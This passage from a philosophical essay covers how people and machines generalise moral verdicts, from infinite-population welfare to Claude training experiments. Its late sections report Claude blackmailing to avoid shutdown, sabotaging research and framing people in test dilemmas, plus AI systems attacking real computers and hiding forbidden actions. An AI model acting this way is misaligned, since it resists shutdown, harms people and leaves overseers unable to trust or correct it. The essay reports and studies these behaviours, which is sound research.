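Economists often limit anonymity to rearrangements of finitely many people. This removes the contradiction, because the rearrangement above moves infinitely many. Yet *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) recounts a proof that no *social welfare function* satisfies both principles if there are at least two possible levels of welfare. Such a function assigns each infinite sequence a number measuring how good it is. Weak Pareto, which requires an improvement only when everyone becomes better off, allows such a function for some sets of welfare levels but not for others. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity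 and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove that a related condition allows one for exactly the same sets, which are those with no subset ordered like the integers, without end in both directions. So a function exists if there are finitely many levels, but not if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1.

Another option is to keep the Pareto principle and weaken anonymity. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) replaces anonymity with the requirement that rearranging two situations in the same way does not change which is better. This still rules out favouring particular people but no longer implies that a situation and its rearrangement are equally good.

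For finite populations, anyone whose ranking is complete and transitive can make this replacement without changing any verdict. Suppose she ranked a situation above one of its rearrangements. By the weaker requirement, she would also have to rank that rearrangement above the result of rearranging it again in the same way, and so on. With finitely many people, repeating a rearrangement eventually restores the original, so she would have to rank the original above itself. She must therefore rank a situation and its rearrangement equally. With infinitely many people, the repetition may never restore the original, so the argument fails. She could not have learned from her verdicts about finite populations which version of impartiality she ought to hold.

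### Principles that state their own conditions

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, can accept that reasons change with circumstances. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Richard Holton gives the example of a compost heap full of worms. Alkaline material is good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already alkaline. A gardener can still write down the rules, as long as they mention the state of the heap as well as the material.

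Moral principles could include their own conditions in the same way. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral particularism*, describes two strategies for doing this. The more direct is to list everything that can cancel a reason. For example, a promise might always be a reason to do what you promised if it was informed and uncoerced, it requires nothing immoral, the promisee has not released you, and so on until the list is complete.

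This works only if the list is finite. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that it must be, because people sometimes know what is right in a particular case. To know this, they have to be sensitive to whatever might cancel the reasons in that case, and nobody could be sensitive to infinitely many things. Väyrynen thinks this argument needs more defence, since it is unclear why the limits of human knowledge should restrict how complicated moral facts are. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a finite list exists, and the agent may not have all of it. The agent in the nine-act example could have a list that was complete except for emergencies.

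Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, *hedges* moral principles by tying them to an explanation. He argues that whenever a fact is a moral reason, something must explain why it is one, and he calls this explanation the reason's basis. For instance, inequality may be bad when and because it is unfair. If some people have less only because of their own choices, the inequality may not be unfair, and then it is not bad. The same explanation covers the rule and its exceptions, so nobody has to list the exceptions in advance.

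Garrett Cullity, in his exchange with Holton, uses a similar idea to explain when enjoyment counts as a reason. Enjoyment is normally a reason to do something, but a person's enjoyment of someone else's suffering is not. Malice cancels the reason because it goes against another norm that a good person follows, the norm against harming people.

An agent who knew why promises count could do much better in emergencies. Suppose they count because other people rely on us and would have a fair complaint if we let them down. Someone expecting a friend for lunch has no fair complaint if the friend stops to save a life. The agent could then work out that such a promise loses its force in an emergency before meeting one. Hedged principles are the most promising way to go beyond the learned cases, because they specify what the agent should look for. But the agent cannot learn why promises count from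 the three verdicts. It needs another source for the explanation, and a wrong explanation would just as easily lead it to wrong judgments.

Hedging helps less with infinite populations. We can restrict anonymity to rearrangements of finitely many people, but the contradiction prompted this restriction, and no earlier explanation of impartiality had given us reason to expect it.

*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) defends a looser conception of moral principles as *generics*, generalisations that tolerate exceptions without indicating how many there are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only fertile females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about 1 per cent of them do. Yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false, even though most books are. On this view, "stealing is wrong" would remain true even if most actual thefts were excusable.

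This explains how a principle can survive so many exceptions, but it also makes the principle a poor basis for new verdicts. If we know only that ducks lay eggs, we should not conclude that a particular duck does. The paper argues that the generic "lying is wrong" gives similarly little support to the claim that a particular lie is wrong. Any real support comes from knowing how common exceptions are among lies of that sort. So the agent would still need a representative set of cases, although the principle might help with teaching children or explaining why a lie was wrong.

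### Recognising the limits of a theory

A rule can be reliable without being true everywhere. Väyrynen observes that "killing is wrong" is a highly reliable guide in the actual world, even though most killings might be justified self-defence in a world like that of the *Mad Max* films, where everyone's life is under constant threat. Someone can rely on this rule without knowing its exact limits, provided she can tell when she is no longer in a world where it works.

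Holton thinks every moral argument needs an extra premise, "That's it", meaning that no further facts and principles overturn the conclusion. "This killing is wrong" follows from "this is a killing" and "killing is wrong, if that's it" only if the extra premise is also true. If the killer was defending himself, the extra premise is false, and the principle no longer supports the verdict, though it can still be true. Nobody can be certain of the extra premise, and an agent extending a judgment to a new case should look for grounds to doubt it. This point doesn't depend on how best to describe particularism, on which Cullity and Holton differ.

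The clearest reason for doubt is a circumstance that was absent from every learned case, such as an emergency or an epidemic. The agent should also be wary if something that was the same in every learned case, like the hour, has changed, or if properties that always occurred together no longer do, as in an act that breaks a promise and saves no one. When the brother phones, two principles that used to agree conflict, and two theories that fitted all the nurse's lessons imply different answers. She should conclude from either fact that her lessons do not settle his case.

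If the agent knows why a reason counted, it can also check whether that explanation applies in the new case. Suppose the brother's health counted because only the diagnosis would tell him which illness to get tested for. That explanation does not apply to the passengers on the bus, because a public warning would protect them without naming the patient. The nurse should therefore not apply her rule to them unchanged.

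An agent that refused to judge any case with an unfamiliar feature would judge very little. In the nine-act example, it would judge only 27 of the 1,022 contexts, those of the cautious extension, because the other 995 involve an emergency, a night-time act or a selection of types that no learned case offered. It is usually better to treat an unfamiliar feature as a reason to ask someone. A single verdict on the choice between a and b in an emergency would show whether breaking a promise still counts against a rescue there. Because the constraint on N makes the same properties matter in every emergency, that answer would bear on all 392 doubtful verdicts.

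But the agent can check for unfamiliar features only among the properties on its list. If the list left out emergencies, an emergency would look like any other context, and the agent would be as confident in its 392 wrong verdicts as in the other 630. Its only warning might be a strong sense that the theory had given the wrong answer, or an objection from somebody whose list included more properties.

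## What happens when people and machines are taught verdicts or reasons

A teacher can reduce this danger by explaining her verdicts. Suppose the nurse's seniors had told her that they refused the employer because only his money, not his health, was at stake. Health would then have been on her list before the brother phoned.

Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether learners who get reasons judge new cases better than learners who get only verdicts. In nearly all of this work, an answer counts as correct if it matches the one the researchers or their experts expected. The results therefore show how well learners pick up a given standard, but not whether that standard is right.

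### Children who explain a story

People often use stories with a moral to teach children about right and wrong, but a child can easily learn the wrong thing from one. Walker and Lombrozo (2017) describe an earlier study in which third and fifth graders read about a character who stops for petrol, gets too much change and returns the extra. The children had to pick another story with the same moral. One option had the same setting, another had the same main character, and in a third the character again paid a bill and got change. Only the fourth had the same theme, with a character who returned something.

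A child who finds the moral of a story set at a petrol station, rather than just matching it to other stories with the same setting, can apply that moral to a different case, such as a lost wallet.

In *Explaining the moral of the story*, Walker and Lombrozo report two experiments with five- and six-year-olds. They prompted some of the children to explain aspects of a story and compared them with a control group. According to Education Week (2017), the first experiment had 48 children, and the prompts were simple "why" questions. The children who explained were better at ignoring striking surface features, finding the moral and applying it to new situations. In some cases, explaining helped more than being told the moral.

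This last result is surprising if reasons help only by adding information, because the children who heard the moral had more information than those who had to answer "why" questions. Walker attributes young children's failures at such tasks often to "where they're attending", not to a lack of ability. A "why" question may direct their attention to the features that matter.

But recognising that two stories share a moral is easier than judging a new act. A child might see that both stories are about honesty and still not know what to do when honesty would hurt a friend. Each story also had a moral to find, so the experiments tested explanation where it was most likely to help.

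### When the pattern has exceptions

Explaining can also make learning worse. *The Hazards of Explanation*, by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, reports two experiments, one about artifacts and one in a social domain, in which people learned to sort examples into categories. Prompting people to explain encouraged them to look for broad patterns. When the patterns had exceptions, the people who explained overgeneralised and learned less well.

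The nurse could make the same mistake. Suppose she has had ten lessons. Nine fit the rule "refuse anyone who lacks the patient's consent", but in the tenth her seniors informed a flatmate who lacked consent and had been exposed to the patient's infection. If she memorises the lessons one by one, she will remember the flatmate but have no verdict on an eleventh caller. If she looks for an explanation, she may settle on the rule and dismiss the flatmate's case as an oddity. She will then have a verdict on every caller, but the wrong one for anyone in the flatmate's position.

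It is sometimes right to ignore an odd lesson, such as the mistaken one about the golf partner. But a preference for broad patterns would lead her to ignore the lesson about the flatmate too.

Williams and colleagues studied categories, and their findings may not apply to moral verdicts. Exceptions to a moral rule usually have a reason of their own, such as the flatmate's health. A learner who tried to explain the exception as well as the rule could find that reason and might then do better than someone who memorised both.

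### Working out how far a rule reaches

Often nobody explains a rule, and the learner has to infer its scope from examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argued in 2016 that people can do this rationally by following the *size principle*. Under this principle, the narrowest rule that fits the examples is the most likely, and it becomes more likely with each further example that fits.

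Suppose the nurse has heard about four breaches of confidentiality, and in each one somebody told an outsider a diagnosis. The rule may forbid only telling, or it may also forbid letting outsiders find out, for instance by leaving a file open. Assume that there are 20 ways of telling and 20 ways of letting someone find out. If the four examples are a random sample of violations, the probability that all four involve telling is 1 under the narrow rule and

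(20/40)⁴ = 1/16

under the broad rule. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the narrow one is now 16 times as likely as the broad one, with a probability of about 94 per cent.

Nichols and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why children might think a rule applies to what people do, and not to every outcome they could prevent. On this account, children only need to notice that the examples they hear about are all things somebody did, so they need neither an innate moral grammar nor an explicit lesson on the difference between doing and allowing.

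The calculation depends on how the nurse heard of the examples. Her seniors can overhear a nurse telling someone a diagnosis, but they rarely catch anyone leaving a file open. If telling is the only kind of breach they notice, four examples of telling are equally likely under both rules, and she has learned nothing about the rule's scope. A senior could fix this with one sentence, such as "outsiders must not find out". One clear advantage of reasons is that they can make up for a biased selection of cases.

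### A model of learning whose welfare counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses similar probabilistic reasoning to explain how children learn to weigh the interests of different people. Adults seldom explain the principles behind these trade-offs, so children learn mostly from what adults decide and from rewards and punishments for their own behaviour.

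In the model, an adult gives different weights to principles about whose welfare matters, such as that of relatives, members of the same group or strangers. The child infers these weights from the adult's choices. Suppose a mother can give 3 units of welfare to her brother or 5 to a stranger, and she helps her brother. If she chose carefully, she gives a stranger's welfare less than 3/5 of the weight she gives her brother's. On another day she gives a different stranger 9 units instead of giving her brother 3, so the weight is more than 1/3. A child who has narrowed the weight to this range can tell that she would choose a stranger who gains 10 units over her brother, but not one who gains 4, whereas a child who merely imitated her would know what to do only in the two situations already seen.

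Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also model whether the child adopts these values. In their model, children move towards the values of people they care about and adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, someone who cares mainly about her own group may start to give all outsiders more weight after becoming fond of one. The researchers use this mechanism to explain how a society's morals can change within a few generations. Presumably a bad experience with one outsider could have the opposite effect.

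Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the model through simulation and did not test it on children, so their results can show that such a learner could get from a few choices to a general theory, but not that children learn this way. The simulated learners also start with the principles and only have to learn how much weight to give each. A child has to work out that kinship matters and hair colour does not, unless she is born with some of this knowledge. The researchers take this possibility seriously and compare moral learning to theories of language in which children set the parameters of an innate grammar.

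### Programs that learn from experts' verdicts

Computer scientists have built programs that also look for the reasons behind verdicts. One of the best known is GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson. As Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit describe it in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, experts list the ethically relevant features of some area of life, then judge dilemmas in which those features conflict. The program uses inductive logic programming, a technique for finding general rules that fit examples, to derive principles about which features are more important. It can then work out which of two acts is right in a new case, provided the same features are relevant.

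The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses GenEth to illustrate a problem about interpretation. For assisted driving, the features include staying in lane and preventing imminent harm. Before a principle about imminent harm can apply to anything, someone or something has to decide what counts as imminent harm. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, thinks that each way of doing this goes wrong:

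- With strict definitions, a machine will behave mechanically. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot rescues a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child's chance of survival was slightly lower.
- With freedom to interpret, a machine may find loopholes. A computer in the same film decides that protecting humanity from harm requires enslaving it.
- If a machine learns the interpretation from human behaviour, it will learn human failings too, and greater abilities could make them worse.

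Arvan proposes that machines should imagine different pasts and futures and keep negotiating with one another about what a principle requires, as he thinks people do.

Arvan is right that a list of reasons is not enough, though films are not evidence about real machines. The nurse had the same difficulty, because she still had to recognise a betrayal after her colleague told her not to betray a confidence. Arvan's objection to learned interpretations is weaker against GenEth, which learns from what experts judge to be right rather than from how people behave. People who would steal in some circumstances can still judge that stealing is wrong, though the experts' judgments may also be mistaken.

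Alcaraz and colleagues (2024) take a more flexible approach, in which each reason has a default weight that circumstances can change. In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is looking at it. The niece also stole a toy earlier that day, so rewarding her would be unfair.

| Reason | Bears on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Eating it | 2 |
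| You would enjoy it | Eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Giving it away | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Giving it away | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Giving it away | −3 |

If we simply add the weights, eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2. An *undercutter* reduces a reason's weight to zero. If your mother released you from the promise, for example, the two options would tie. An *amplifier* increases a weight and an *attenuator* reduces it. If the niece had not eaten all day and her hunger counted double, giving her the cake would score 5 and win. This lets a reason's weight vary with context, as holists want, while keeping a default weight for ordinary cases.

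In the cake example, Alcaraz and colleagues set the weights themselves. To learn weights from decided cases, they use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of weights and scores each by how well it reproduces the known verdicts. It then varies and recombines the best sets over many rounds.

Underdetermination affects weights too. In the nine-act example, let saving a life have weight s and breaking a promise weight −p. The three verdicts require only that s > p > 0, so weights of 3 and −1 fit, as do 3 and −2. Suppose the agent could save a life by breaking two promises, or do nothing and keep both. With the first weights the rescue scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent should do it, but with the second it scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the agent should not. An algorithm that returns only its best set of weights would give one of these answers without any sign that the other was possible.

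### Corrections that include a reason

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that is given reasons, whereas GenEth and the genetic algorithm have to find them. The agent learns by reinforcement, trying actions and getting rewards for the good ones. Its task is to deliver packages across a narrow bridge in a simple simulated world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by walking into them.

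At first, the agent may have no moral rules and walk past someone who is drowning. A "moral judge", who can be a person or another program, then corrects it by saying what it should have done and why. The agent adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them". The same kind of correction can teach it to wait when someone is on the bridge. If a person on the bridge is blocking the way to a person in the water, the agent cannot follow both rules, and another correction teaches it which rule takes priority. From then on, a filter blocks any action that conflicts with the agent's obligations.

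The reason helps here by identifying which facts matter. Suppose ten recorded facts are true when the agent makes its mistake. A rule could use any combination of one or more of them, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible rules. "You should have rescued him" is consistent with every rule, but adding "because he was drowning" singles out one. The agent can then apply that rule anywhere on the map, whatever it is carrying.

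But the priorities in this design are fixed. Once rescuing outranks waiting, it does so whether one person or five are on the bridge, unless someone adds a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

Baum and colleagues left the evaluation for later. In 2025 Lisa Dargasz built the first implementation for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from case-by-case feedback and acted on the obligations that followed from them. Dargasz also compared this approach with a popular alternative, which gives agents a separate reward for moral behaviour.

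The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that an agent can recover reasons from a perfectly consistent teacher. Human teachers might give different reasons for the same verdict on different days. The tests also compared two designs that differ in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of adding reasons to the feedback.

In the thesis, an agent that ranks rescuing above not pushing might knock one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz regards this as arguably justifiable, but many people would reject the ranking, since most condemn pushing one man off a footbridge even to save five. Because the ranking is explicit, anyone who disagrees with it knows exactly what to change. If the agent had learned only from rewards, they would have to work out from its behaviour why it pushed people.

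### Language models that name a reason first

Researchers can make a more direct comparison with language models by training copies of the same model on the same cases, with and without reasons. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, using two collections of everyday moral situations, SocialChem and MIC. In one situation, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. The correct judgment is "You should." The situation also comes with a *moral foundation*, a broad concern such as fairness, and a rule of thumb, "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs."

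The researchers trained some copies to give only the judgment and others to state the foundation, the rule of thumb or both first. They used 10,000 samples and then tested the models on situations they had held back. The scores below measure how much the wording of Mistral-7B's judgment overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| What the model learned to produce | SocialChem | MIC |
|---|---|---|
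| Judgment only | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Foundation, then judgment | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb, then judgment | 0.464 | 0.061 |
| Foundation, rule of thumb, then judgment | 0.463 | 0.306 |

Naming the foundation helped on both collections. The rule of thumb alone helped just as much on SocialChem but made the model slightly worse on MIC. Liu and colleagues suggest that rules of thumb make training harder because they are much longer than judgments. Another possible cause is that the model had to produce its own rule for each new situation, and a bad rule could lead it to a bad judgment.

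These scores are a poor measure of whether the judgments were correct. "You should" and "it's good" express the same verdict but have no words in common. Some of the improvement could come from models learning the expected phrasing.

Liu and colleagues also investigated how the models reached their judgments. For each new situation, they split a sample of training cases in half by how similar the model's internal representation of each case was to that of the new situation, and by how well the model had learned the case. In 97 to 99.8 per cent of new situations, the models that learned only judgments were more likely to give the judgments from the more similar half. The researchers conclude that the models generalise from similarities in language, and that this limits what they can learn about morality. In SocialChem, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke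 weed" share a moral foundation, authority, but have little wording in common.

The evidence does not support a conclusion this strong. Every good judge treats similar cases alike, so it matters which similarities the models respond to. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the ten most helpful training cases had the same foundation as the new case. Training with foundations mostly did not increase that share. But they ran the same check on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Language models are very good at this task, yet only about half of the helpful cases had the right label. A model can therefore judge reliably even when the share is low.

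### Teaching Claude why

The models in that study are small by current standards. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a comparison on larger ones, *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop the company's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent and could achieve its goal by unethical means. In one, it learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests.

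They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, using extra instructions that encouraged the AI to think about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

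The most efficient training used entirely different cases, conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The advice follows Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
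| The same, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice achieved the same result as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words).

This is the best evidence so far that reasons help a learner extend verdicts to new cases. The examples with and without better reasoning showed the same behaviour in the same kind of situation, and the results were similar when the researchers limited every set to 8,000 conversations. Training on advice also helped beyond the three dilemmas, giving the model the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour on a broader automated test of Claude's behaviour. Training on plain good behaviour in similar dilemmas made the model look safer in the three dilemmas but did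 not improve its results on broader tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through documents about it and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included characters' reasons as well as their actions. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the effect of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

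Other results suggest that including reasons is not enough. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first response and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19 per cent of the tests, hardly better than with no training. The first responses were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so the quality of the advice seems to have made most of the difference.

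In another experiment, the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded software tools to training conversations about harmful requests, without changing the users' requests. The model then improved faster on the dilemmas, although it had been given no new moral reasons. A learner that sees a verdict hold in varied surroundings has evidence that the surroundings do not matter, which is part of what it would have learned from a reason.

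Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging picture in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended values, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

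The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but they warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures. A model's rate of bad behaviour on those tests can fall from 22 per cent to almost zero, and the model can still behave badly in situations nobody thought to test.

### How much a reason tells the learner

A learner who receives reasons usually gets more information than one who receives only verdicts, so comparing the two is unfair. The nurse's four lessons about consent, health and relatives left 16 possible rules. If a senior adds, "We tell people who have the patient's consent or whose own health is at stake, and nobody else," only one rule is left. But the nurse could have learned just as much from four more verdicts, one for each combination of features her lessons did not cover.

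To test whether reasons help beyond the information they supply, an experimenter could give one group the senior's explanation and the other group the four extra verdicts. If both groups then judged new callers equally well, the explanation would have helped only by supplying information. That would still be a good argument for explaining, because each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations to cover, while the explanation stays the same length.

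The existing experiments do not make this comparison, but two suggest that information is not the whole explanation. Some of the children did better when they had to explain a story than when they heard its moral. Claude learned more from 3 million tokens of good advice than from 30 million tokens of plain good behaviour, though the advice may have contained more moral information per token.

Another useful control would be to give some learners equally long but irrelevant explanations. If they did as well as learners given good explanations, the content of the reasons would not explain the benefit. The unrevised advice to Claude's users comes closest to this control, and its poor results suggest that the content matters.

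### Stated reasons and real ones

A learner can also be given a reason that did not produce the verdict. The nurse's seniors may say that they refused the employer to protect a confidence, when they were really worried about a complaint. If she believes them, she will refuse other callers even when a complaint is impossible, though her seniors might not refuse those callers.

When Kutasov and colleagues write about Claude's reasoning in their training examples, they mean the explanation it gives the user, not its internal reasoning. Training on good explanations might improve the process that produces Claude's decisions, or it might partly teach Claude to produce good explanations. Blackmail dropped greatly, so more than the explanations changed, but this doesn't show that Claude now acts for the reasons it gives. That is becoming harder to check because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos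 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One way to check is to change a feature that should make no difference and see whether the verdict changes, as we did by swapping the coffee cups. Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4, before any of the new training, by changing the AI's name in a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, but the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was not called Claude. The researchers think that under another name the model relied less on its safety training and more on the stories about AI in its earlier training data.

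Models that had been taught the constitution showed a related gap. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.
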